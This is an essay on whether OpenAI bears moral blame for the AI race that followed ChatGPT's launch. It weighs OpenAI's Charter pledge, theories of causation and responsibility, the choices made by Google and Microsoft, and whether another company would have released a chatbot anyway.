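Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues, roughly, that it is wrong to deliberately assure people that you will do something, knowing they want that assurance, and then fail to do it, unless they consent or you have a special justification. On this view, OpenAI owed most to those who had relied on the Charter, including some of its staff. Hilton's impression in 2022 was that only a minority of staff had joined mainly to reduce existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity's future, but that significantly more had joined to reduce risks of some kind or because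 of other principles in the Charter. Most of the public had never heard of OpenAI, so they had no expectations of it.

Other philosophers, such as David Owens, think a promise gives someone else authority over what the promiser does, whether or not anyone relies on the promise. Altman's remark fits this view better, since he was inviting the public to hold OpenAI to its word. But nobody can accept a promise on behalf of humanity. For the same reason, nobody can release OpenAI from it, and OpenAI cannot release itself just by changing its mind.

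On either view, people can complain of a broken promise only if the promise covered the act, and the clause did not cover releasing a chatbot. But promises can create duties that nobody spells out. If you promise to drive a friend to hospital on Saturday morning and get drunk late on Friday night, you have not yet broken your word, but your friend can fairly be angry. Similarly, a company that has pledged to help end a late-stage race has a reason not to make that race more likely or harder to end. Stop-and-assist works best when a careful project has only one serious rival, because that rival can end the competition by joining it. If one of six companies drops out to help another, four rivals remain. The launch drew in competitors, which reduced the good that OpenAI could do by keeping its pledge.

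Hedley and colleagues also argue that OpenAI committed itself to a higher standard than an ordinary company and repeatedly benefited from being a charity. As a nonprofit it raised $130.5 million from donors who believed in its mission. It is fair to judge a company more strictly if it gained money, recruits and trust by promising restraint.

Every company has a duty not to endanger people carelessly, whatever it has published. Only the further complaint that OpenAI did not live up to its own principles depends on the Charter. This complaint may seem to punish candour, since a rival with no charter could release the same chatbot and face less criticism. Other companies might learn to promise nothing, but they would also give up the recruits and goodwill that such promises attract.

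For the launch, that extra complaint is the modest one that OpenAI followed the wording of its pledge but neglected its purpose. The Charter also proves that OpenAI's leaders knew about the danger of a race, but that knowledge already counts against them when we ask what they could foresee, and counting it twice would be unfair.

### What became of the clause

OpenAI may have weakened the clause long before ChatGPT. The New Yorker investigation *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (2026), by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, draws on more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes. According to Tech Brew, the clause was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto any merger under it.

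Amodei now runs a competitor, and his notes give only his side. A veto over mergers would still have left OpenAI free to stop competing on its own. But it would have let Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI's success, block a merger, the fullest kind of help OpenAI could give another project. If the report is accurate, it matters for judging the launch, because by 2022 OpenAI had spent three years advertising a pledge that it could not fully keep without Microsoft's consent.

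Like the agreements that investors and employees signed, OpenAI's operating agreement ranked the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. It is unclear how Microsoft's veto fitted with these terms.

Competition law could also make the clause harder to carry out, because it makes it risky for companies to agree to wait. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists limits on output and the division of markets among the antitrust concerns that cooperation between AI companies can raise. An agreement to stop competing with a rival could raise both concerns.

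In their 2025 letter, Hedley and colleagues asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to make sure that OpenAI kept the clause. Altman had named the freedom to stop and assist as one of the benefits of nonprofit control, but OpenAI had not said whether the restructured company would honour the pledge. The nonprofit kept control, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. Nearly everyone who would decide whether to stop competing therefore also has duties to a business that would lose by stopping.

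That decision no longer looks remote, because there is a good argument that the timing in the Charter's example has already been met. In January 2025 Altman said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Anyone who still believes this in January 2027 thinks that AGI has a better-than-even chance of arriving within two years. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI.

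The rest of the clause still lets OpenAI decline to help a rival by saying that it is ahead, or that no rival is careful enough to deserve its help. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no lab had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That could excuse OpenAI from joining a competitor, but it also comes close to describing the race that OpenAI said in 2018 it feared.

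On 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*. They omit the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than that clause because it does not depend on a rival being ahead, but it is also weaker because Altman only predicts collaboration, whereas the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing.

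In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain what had happened to the pledge. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that under one of the new principles, adaptability, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but in June the company said in its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) that the five new principles guide its work. An employee who joined because of the pledge can't tell from these documents whether it still applies.

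On 30 November 2026, exactly four years after the launch, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of restraint. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but calls for limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. They want every leading lab to accept the limits, which would slow a race far more than one company's pledge could. But until the others agree, OpenAI can cite their refusal as a reason to carry on. The 2018 clause did not make OpenAI's duty depend on what other companies had agreed to.

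## Do the free choices of Google and Microsoft reduce OpenAI's blame?

Google executives declared a code red and released Bard over the reviewers' objections, and Microsoft executives decided to put a chatbot in Bing. A defender of the launch can argue that OpenAI is less to blame for the race because these executives could have decided otherwise.

1. Google and Microsoft chose freely to hurry, and they knew the risks.
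2. They acted separately from OpenAI.
3. When people make a free and informed choice to do something harmful, the responsibility is theirs. It does not extend to someone whose earlier act merely gave them the occasion.
4. So Google and Microsoft are responsible for their rush, and OpenAI is not.

### The stranger with the petrol

The idea that a free choice cuts off earlier responsibility comes from law. Its best-known defence is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, which starts from how people ordinarily talk about causes. If a walker drops a lit cigarette and a breeze spreads the fire through a forest, people will say the walker burned the forest down, because a breeze is a normal part of the surroundings. But if a stranger finds the small fire and pours petrol on it, people will say the stranger burned the forest down.

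Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, as quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), says that the earlier person is normally not responsible if the later person's intervention was "free, deliberate, and informed", the later person meant to exploit the situation, and the two were not acting together. Summers (2018) notes in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that Hart and Honoré thought this could hold even when the later choice was natural and probable. On their view, OpenAI would not be responsible for the rush merely because it could have foreseen it.

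Critics complained that Hart and Honoré treated their own sense of English as everyone's. Psychologists have since tested how people pick out one cause among many, and Summers concludes that the results broadly support the special place of human choices, though the principle needs refining.

Honoré also argued that such a limit lets people count their achievements as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a student who could not have passed an exam without parents, teachers and perhaps a doctor. If they had all caused the success in the same sense, it would not be specially the student's own. Similarly, OpenAI built ChatGPT on Google's transformer design, but hardly anyone thinks this makes Google responsible for ChatGPT.

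But explaining an event does not necessarily settle who is to blame for it. Google released Bard in March 2023 because its executives decided to. This is a good explanation, but it leaves open whether somebody else wrongly put those executives in a position where they were likely to decide that way.

### Pressure, and doors left unlocked

For Hart and Honoré, a later choice breaks the causal chain only if it is fully voluntary. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* lists what can make a choice less voluntary: duress, a predicament that the earlier person created, or the lack of a fair choice. In a 1983 English case, a man used a teenage girl as a shield while firing at police officers, who fired back and killed her. The court held him responsible for her death even though the officers had chosen to shoot.

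Another exception covers people who should have guarded against the very thing someone else chose to do. In 1948 an English court made a decorator pay for jewellery stolen from his client's house after he went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. Although the thief acted freely, the decorator was liable because the reason for locking a door is that thieves may come.

This second exception is a serious problem for OpenAI's defenders. If the launch was careless because it might start a race, it was careless because rivals might decide to hurry, so those decisions cannot also clear OpenAI. Otherwise nobody could be blamed for starting a race or inciting a riot.

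The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a different result. Someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, which forces a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. The person who blocked the path is responsible if the walker falls in, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by. The natural explanation is that blocking the path was wrong because the walker might fall into the canal, not because a stranger might attack them.

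MIT OpenCourseWare asks whether this reasoning is circular, since courts look for the cause of a harm partly to decide who was negligent. It isn't necessarily circular, because we can judge whether leaving a door unlocked is careless before any thief arrives, and we can judge the release of a chatbot the same way.

The decorator, though, had agreed to look after the house. OpenAI had taken on no such responsibility for Google's caution and had only the ordinary duty not to endanger people carelessly. That duty is a weaker basis for blame, but it can be enough. If a man left a loaded gun on the counter of a crowded bar and a customer picked it up and fired, people would still blame the man who left it, even though he had made no promise to anyone.

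### Feinberg's objection

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that Hart and Honoré had picked the wrong test. He asked how predictable the later choice was, whether or not it was free. The more predictable the choice, the less it separates the earlier act from the harm. A choice can be predictable because people commonly act that way, or because the person who acted first knew something special about the person who made it.

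Feinberg also compared influencing people to pulling a trigger. If a slight pull is enough to make someone act, that person's own character explains most of what follows, but whoever pulled has a larger part in the result if a very strong pull was needed.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to a recent English case, in which a woman threw acid over her former lover while he slept. He endured months of treatment in the hope of improving, and when doctors ruled that out, he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium. His decision was deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré's formula might seem to clear her of his death. Feinberg's account does not clear her, because only the ruin of his life could have led him to choose death. The jury was less sure that she was responsible for his death, and convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm rather than murder.

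A predictable reaction can owe little to what provoked it, as when someone with a famously short temper throws a punch over a mild joke. Microsoft in 2022 was like that person. It had been preparing its products since the summer, so it hardly needed ChatGPT to provoke it. Google had held back its chatbots for years, and it took ChatGPT's enormous public success to change that. The launch therefore explains much more of Google's haste than of Microsoft's, even though Google's was harder to predict.

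### Four kinds of influence

OpenAI influenced Google and Microsoft in different ways. The table separates four things one party can do to another, with an everyday example of each.

| | Everyday example | OpenAI and Google | OpenAI and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Giving an opportunity** | You leave your car unlocked where thefts are common, and someone steals it. | No. Google could already have released a chatbot. | Yes. Microsoft got its best chance in years to challenge Google in search. |
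| **Giving a reason** | You offer a builder a bonus for finishing early, and he skips the safety checks. | Yes. ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. | Yes. Microsoft had a share in OpenAI's future profits. |
| **Provoking** | You taunt a man with a short temper, and he hits a bystander. | In effect, but there is no evidence that OpenAI meant to. | Hardly. Microsoft's plans were older than ChatGPT. |
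| **Supplying the means** | You lend your car to a friend who always speeds. | No. Google used its own model. | Yes. Bing's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. |

In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that giving someone a reason to act, even a true one, can be as bad as doing the deed oneself. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, and he expects an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar freely does so. In another version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of success. Blomberg thinks Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both versions, because each time he does something that he intends and expects to end in Mouzone's death. In the first version, Omar is fully to blame as well.

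The example depends on Stringer's intention. OpenAI's executives wanted to get ahead of Anthropic, and no account of the launch suggests that they hoped Google would panic.

Jimmy Doyle took a middle position on provocation during an argument over whether the American and British governments shared the blame for the London bombings of summer 2005. In a passage that a commenter quotes in Crooked Timber's *Jimmy Doyle on human agency* (2005), Doyle accepts that only the free agent causes that agent's act. But he thinks that "we are responsible for more than we cause", and that someone who tempts, incites or predictably enrages another person may share responsibility for what that person does. So people who agree with Hart and Honoré about causes can still hold OpenAI partly responsible for Google's rush.

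### Google

Google was very well informed when it made its decision. It had its own model and years of research, and its employees had described Bard's faults in writing before the public could use it. Google could also afford to wait, since its parent company, Alphabet, made about $60 billion in profit in 2022.

The order of events counts against the best argument that Google was not free, which is that investors would have punished it for waiting. Google declared its code red in December 2022, and Alphabet's shares did not fall until February, after Google had already announced Bard. The fall may have helped push Google to release Bard to the public in March, but it cannot explain the earlier decision to hurry.

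Alphabet's shareholders also had less power than those of most companies. The founders, Page and Brin, held special shares that gave them just over half the votes. Other investors could sell their shares or complain, but they could not replace the board against the founders' wishes, and the founders had approved the plans to add chatbot features to search. A falling share price still hurts a company that pays its staff partly in shares, but that is ordinary business pressure, nothing like what police officers under fire face.

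Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has not claimed that anyone forced him to act. According to OnMSFT's summary of his Wired interview, he said that Google was "still being deliberate where we need to be" and that he felt very comfortable about its position. Chief executives rarely admit to panic, so this is weak evidence of how he felt in December 2022, but it makes it harder to believe that Google acted under duress. The threat to Google's main business also turned out to be small. By October 2023, Bing's chatbot had produced few gains in market share, according to Fortune (2023). Google could not have foreseen that result, though it could have known that people do not abandon a search engine in a few weeks.

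Some of OpenAI's defenders excuse the launch by saying that OpenAI feared Anthropic. Defenders can use this excuse or argue that Google's free choice reduces OpenAI's blame, but each argument weakens the other. OpenAI was reacting to a rumour, while Google was reacting to a real and very popular product. If the rumour made OpenAI's choice less than free, then ChatGPT made Google's choice even less free, and Google's choice no longer reduces OpenAI's blame. If Google was free to wait, then OpenAI was too, and the rumour doesn't excuse the launch.

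Google acted freely enough to be fully responsible for what it did, but this reduces OpenAI's blame for some of Google's decisions more than for others. OpenAI's leaders had reason to expect that a successful chatbot would make Google hurry. They had much less reason to expect that Google would release Bard after two of its own reviewers had recommended against it, and they had no way to test Bard themselves. If someone had died after following Bard's advice on scuba diving, the family's complaint would have been against Google. Google's free choice is therefore a good defense against blaming OpenAI for Bard's particular faults, but a much weaker one against blaming it for the general rush.

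### Microsoft

Hart and Honoré's formula does not cover people who act together, and OpenAI and Microsoft were partners. Microsoft supplied money and computing power, OpenAI supplied the model for the new Bing, and Altman appeared with Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to announce it, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI therefore cannot treat the new Bing as an outsider's independent decision.

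A defender of OpenAI might reply that the law sometimes clears even those who supply the means of harm. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of a man who prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user was an informed adult who made his own decision. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that it is strange to treat an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice.

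Microsoft's executives were freer than that. But the heroin user risked his own life, and such a choice deserves respect partly because it is his to make. Bing's risks fell largely on its users and the wider public, who had no say in the partnership. As Microsoft's supplier, OpenAI also stood to gain from Bing's success. If OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly, that counts in its favour, but it could also have withheld the model until Microsoft agreed.

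Microsoft knew the dangers too, because its earlier chatbot, Tay, had failed. After that experience, it could not claim to be surprised when a chatbot misbehaved in public. Fortune (2023) suggested that Tay's failure may even have helped Microsoft gain its early lead over Google.

Nadella was open about what he wanted from Google. In an interview that TechCentral published, he called the day of the Bing announcement "the first day of a new race" and said that Google "will have to innovate". In the interview where he said "we made them dance", he also called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped it would want to show that it could dance. By Blomberg's reasoning, these remarks matter because someone who intends and brings about another party's free response can be fully to blame for it if it is wrong.

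Nadella wanted Google to compete, however, and nothing in his remarks suggests that he wanted it to ignore its reviewers. He also overstated Microsoft's influence, because ChatGPT had already made Google hurry in December 2022. Later in 2023 he attributed the challenge to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). His remarks are good evidence that Microsoft welcomed a race, but not that it started one. They are not direct evidence of OpenAI's aims either, although Altman had taken part in the announcement and OpenAI's model was supposed to make Google "dance".

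Nadella's choice of words is also evidence against Hart and Honoré, who claimed to describe how ordinary people talk about causes. When Nadella said that Microsoft "made" Google dance, people understood him without taking him to mean that Google had no choice.

Microsoft would have released the new Bing even if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Bing therefore adds to OpenAI's responsibility as a supplier and partner in early 2023, but it adds little to the case against launching ChatGPT in November 2022.

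### Is there only so much blame to go round?

Blaming Google more doesn't have to mean blaming OpenAI less, though people often talk as if there were a fixed amount of blame to divide between them. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this idea of blame in 1985. If two factory managers each secretly dump enough poison into a lake to kill all the fish, neither deserves less blame because the other did the same.

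If each manager instead dumps only half of a lethal dose, each contributes less to the result and may deserve less blame for it, though Zimmerman thinks even this makes no difference. The reduction would be just as large if the other half of the poison had seeped out of the rocks, so it does not depend on the other manager's guilt. The launch resembles half a dose because it took decisions at Google to turn it into a rush. That may be a reason to blame OpenAI less than a single company that had done both parts. But OpenAI's part would have been the same if Google's executives had acted innocently, so how badly they behaved does not affect any reduction in OpenAI's blame.

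The idea that blame is divided like a cake may come from compensation. If a court awards a victim £100,000 and one defendant pays £70,000, the other owes £30,000. Moral criticism does not have to add up to a fixed total. In the case of the girl whom the police shot, the gunman was guilty of a crime and the police were liable for negligence, and neither finding cancelled the other. For the same reason, Google cannot reduce its blame by pointing out that OpenAI went first.

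Even if blame has no fixed total, it extends to others, such as chip makers and ChatGPT's first users, only if they were at fault and had some reason to expect the harm. A student who tried a free chatbot out of curiosity meets neither condition.

### How far OpenAI's responsibility extends

Free choices do matter when many of them follow one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's leaders could have seen a 70% chance that Google would hurry after a successful launch, and a 70% chance of each later step given the one before. The chance of the whole sequence is 70% after one step, 49% after two and about 17% after five. By Feinberg's test, OpenAI's connection to its rivals' actions therefore weakens with each decision they made. It is strongest for the scramble at Google in December 2022 and very weak for the spending plans and product launches of 2025.

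OpenAI's lack of intent also limits its blame, even at the start of the sequence. Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who brings about another's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence is to blame for it, but less than fully. OpenAI's leaders did not set out to make Google lower its standards. If they were careless about the risk that it would, they share the blame for Google's haste, but less than if they had wanted Google to cut corners.

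## Would another company have released a chatbot soon anyway, and does that matter?

Several companies already had working chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A defender of the launch can argue that one of them would soon have started the race if OpenAI had not. This is the replaceability defence, the claim that an act deserves less blame because someone else would soon have done the same. It depends on a prediction about the other companies and on a moral principle that makes the prediction relevant to blame.

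### What rivals had in November 2022

| System | Developer | Position on 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | The public could try a few narrow demonstrations |
| Sparrow | DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns | In a research paper since September, closed to the public |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Open to Americans since August, unpopular |
| Galactica | Meta | Withdrawn about two weeks earlier |
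| Character.AI | A start-up of former Google researchers | Open to the public since September |
| Claude | Anthropic | Trained in the spring, in use for safety research |

Meta had hesitated the least, but neither of its systems was much of a rival to ChatGPT. Galactica was a tool for writing about science, and scientists quickly got it to produce convincing nonsense. Character.AI was popular with its early users, who talked to imitations of famous people such as Socrates, but it was more useful for entertainment than for work or homework.

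Sparrow was closer to ChatGPT in design, since DeepMind had also trained it on people's ratings of its answers. It could also search Google for evidence. In DeepMind's tests, it gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence to 78% of factual questions, and people who tried to trick it into breaking its rules succeeded 8% of the time. In January 2023 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, told Time magazine that the company was considering a private trial of Sparrow that year.

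DeepMind may have had something similar even earlier. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer who worked there and now leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote in August 2026 that a system called LMChat was almost ChatGPT a year earlier. Jay reports in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (2026) that Sottiaux said Google was too nervous to release it and barred DeepMind from launching anything that might disrupt Google's business. He was replying to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research and had said that Google had an internal chatbot before ChatGPT but people there thought Google Search was more useful. Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) reports Dean's explanation that the chatbot sometimes got things wrong and had some safety problems.

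Hassabis gave a similar account in a 2026 interview with the journalist Cleo Abram for her programme Huge Conversations. DeepMind was "playing around with" the same technology, he said, "as were the other leading labs", but OpenAI scaled it up and released it. None of them expected it to go viral. He thinks people who build such systems are so aware of the flaws that they fail to see how useful the public might find the systems anyway.

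All three men have reasons to tell the story this way. Google looks better if it was level with OpenAI and merely more careful, and Sottiaux left Google for the company that dared to launch. But they agree that OpenAI had no secret that its rivals lacked, and Google's research papers support them.

That helps the defence less than it seems to. If Google had a good chatbot for a year without releasing it, it could have taken OpenAI's place but showed little sign of wanting to. And if nobody expected chatbots to be so popular, no company had a strong commercial reason to rush one out.

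### How long would Google have waited?

The researchers who built Google's chatbot had been trying to release it for years. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from 2023, describes how Daniel De Freitas began the chatbot as a side project and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined him. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, then to build the chatbot into its voice assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives refused each time, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

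Google came closer in May 2022, when it considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its annual conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it fired that year after he claimed publicly that LaMDA was sentient. He says Google dropped the plan because his conclusions were causing controversy inside the company. If he is right, Google might otherwise have released a chatbot six months before OpenAI did. Google's search team had also been testing AI-written answers internally since early 2022.

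Pichai told an audience in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He added that the chatbot still had many problems in late 2022 and that releasing it then would have been risky. Pichai has an interest in making the gap sound short because Google came second, and he was speaking three years later.

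Pichai was more cautious at the time. The top-voted question at a staff meeting in December 2022 was whether Google had missed an opportunity, according to Windows Central's *Google won't make a competitor to Microsoft Azure-powered ChatGPT*. Pichai and Dean replied that Google's models were just as capable but that it had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to The Verge's *Google won’t launch ChatGPT rival because of ‘reputational risk’* (2022). Pichai said Google had a lot planned for 2023, but ChatGPT had already been out for two weeks, so some of those plans may have been a response to it.

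The evidence suggests that Google would probably have released something in 2023. It might well have been narrow. One of Google's public LaMDA demonstrations talked only about dogs.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than for public products. It started to deploy Claude later, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

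The same statement describes the dilemma behind this choice. Anthropic believes that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so its researchers need to build such models to study those dangers. It also says it must not speed up the release of dangerous technology in the name of safety. Training Claude and keeping it private served both aims for a while.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, interprets the delay as a costly signal. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, was one of its authors, and the passage about Anthropic later led to a quarrel between her and Altman. Any company can say that it cares about safety, so the statement alone tells outsiders very little. A costly signal is more informative because the sender pays a price for going back on it. The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost:

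- A government or company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- It sinks a cost when it pays at the start, for example by building a testing centre.
- It accepts an installment cost when it will go on paying in the future.
- It pays a reducible cost when it spends money up front but can earn some of it back.

The paper classifies the delay of Claude's release as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue it could not recover. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper says that by waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause.

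Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude could only work as a signal if others knew about it, and Anthropic seems to have explained it publicly only in March 2023. In November 2022, OpenAI's executives had heard a false rumour that Claude was about to come out, and they saw it as a threat. If Anthropic had announced that summer that it had a chatbot and would not be the first to release one, they might have dismissed the rumour. But everyone else would also have learned how good chatbots had become.

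Sceptics doubt that conscience explains all of the delay. Anthropic was a small company, little more than a year old when it trained Claude, and serving a chatbot to the public takes a lot of staff and chips. It also had little need for customers, having raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from people at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November. In *Anthropic*, a discussion of the company's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader recalled that Claude's first limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy and a month before Google invested $300 million. Those dates are consistent with Anthropic waiting while it had money and launching when it needed more. But they explain less well why it waited in the first place, since a company that cared only about money could have launched in the summer and raised even more.

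A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, also questioned the release itself. The reader had heard from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front in AI but not lead, so as not to speed up a race, but thought Claude was better than anything the public could use when Anthropic released it. The company's own wording allows for this, because it said only that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had become smaller.

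Anthropic's later conduct has also led some people to reinterpret its earlier delay. In 2026, as competition grew, it amended a core safety principle. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). But a company's aims can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this weakness of costly signals between states. The standard theory assumes that a sender's aims stay fixed, but leaders are replaced and power may change what they want. The same problem applies to a company under growing commercial pressure. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of its motives in 2022, and its restraint in 2022 was never a good guide to what it would do later.

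OpenAI's replaceability defence depends partly on why Anthropic delayed releasing Claude. If the delay was sincere, Anthropic was waiting for somebody else to go first, so it could not have been the company that replaced OpenAI. If the delay was mainly about money, Anthropic would probably have released Claude in 2023 after the collapse of FTX, whatever OpenAI did. The defence is therefore stronger the less sincere Anthropic's delay was. Some mixture of the two motives seems most likely, and the need for money would have made it harder for Anthropic to wait indefinitely.

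### Was a race inevitable?

Even if a chatbot was bound to appear, the race that followed might not have been inevitable. DeepMind's historian Sebastian Mallaby leans towards thinking it was, and a respectable tradition supports him. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They took this as a sign that inventions arrive once the necessary knowledge exists, whoever is working on them. Large language models fit this pattern well, since at least five companies built similar ones within about two years.

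*Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, is unconvinced and points out that AI companies had generally been cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI changed its policy. It also finds that much of Mallaby's own history traces the race to the ambitions of OpenAI co-founders Altman and Elon Musk, and it considers competition with China mostly a rationalization. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", which implies that such incentives existed beforehand. He could reply that they were weak and that any popular chatbot would have destroyed them.

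Ogburn and Thomas listed inventions, but the dispute over ChatGPT is about a release, and companies sometimes keep an invention to themselves for years. Google built a tool that could identify a stranger from a photograph, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had decided not to release it. A small start-up called Clearview AI later collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold a similar tool to the police, as The New York Times revealed in 2020.

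Google's restraint therefore did not keep the technology out of use, because Clearview, which had less reputation to lose, went ahead. The Verge made the same point about chatbots in December 2022, noting that reputational damage matters little to a newcomer. This supports Mallaby's argument. But Google did not respond to Clearview by releasing its own face-recognition service. Clearview faced lawsuits and fines, and most of the public never used it, whereas ChatGPT was popular immediately.

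The comparison suggests that some company would have released a good general chatbot within a year or two, since several could have done so and at least one would probably have needed money or grown impatient. Whether a race followed would have depended much more on how people received the chatbot.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that it will go on without him. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts that this argument sometimes works. But he thinks people use it too readily because they overlook side effects. For instance, when one scientist joins, the work looks more respectable,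 which makes it easier for the next to join.

Most of the companies that could have released a chatbot were holding back, though OpenAI's executives could have told themselves that one of them would do so soon. The launch of ChatGPT made it much harder for those companies to keep holding back, and that side effect is a large part of the complaint against OpenAI.

Glover also describes 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, but each bandit can say that he made nobody noticeably hungrier, because nobody can notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that a tiny share in a harm has to count as a tiny share, not as nothing. Each company in a large industry could make the bandits' excuse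 by saying that its own haste barely changed the industry's overall speed.

Derek Parfit discussed this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using cases where more than one cause is enough to produce the harm. In one, two people shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but that doesn't excuse them, just as it didn't excuse the two managers who each poisoned the lake. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself.

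In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks him into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this and can save someone else's life by doing something that will also kill Parfit immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because it would not shorten Parfit's life in a way that matters and would greatly benefit the other person.

A defender would like to compare OpenAI to Y. That comparison works only if the harm was already on its way, OpenAI's leaders knew it, and launching first did some important good. But the rivals were like people who owned poison and had not given it to anyone, and OpenAI's leaders had only a rumour that one of them was about to release a chatbot.

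### Backup causes

The launch differs from the double shooting because only one company acted. The others were at most backup causes, which would have produced the outcome if the actual cause had been absent. Backup causes do little to reduce blame. If an arsonist burns down a house on Monday that a second arsonist was going to burn down on Friday, the first has in one sense deprived the owner of only four days in the house, but people would still blame him for destroying it.

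The arsonist meant to do harm and OpenAI did not, so cases of carelessness are a better guide. In 1969 the House of Lords considered a man whose leg a careless driver had injured. Before the trial, robbers shot him in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that he owed nothing for the period after the shooting, because the man would have lost the use of the leg anyway. The court held him liable for that period too. In 1981 the same court considered a worker who had injured his back through his employer's fault and later developed an unrelated spinal disease. It held that the employer owed nothing for the years after the disease appeared, because the disease would have ended the man's working life anyway.

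The judges in the second case criticized the reasoning in the first, and lawyers still argue about how to reconcile the two. One plausible difference is that the robbers were wrongdoers, whereas disease can happen to anyone. If wrongdoers could all blame one another, the driver would say that the robbers had destroyed the leg, the robbers would say that it was already damaged, and the victim would not be fully compensated.

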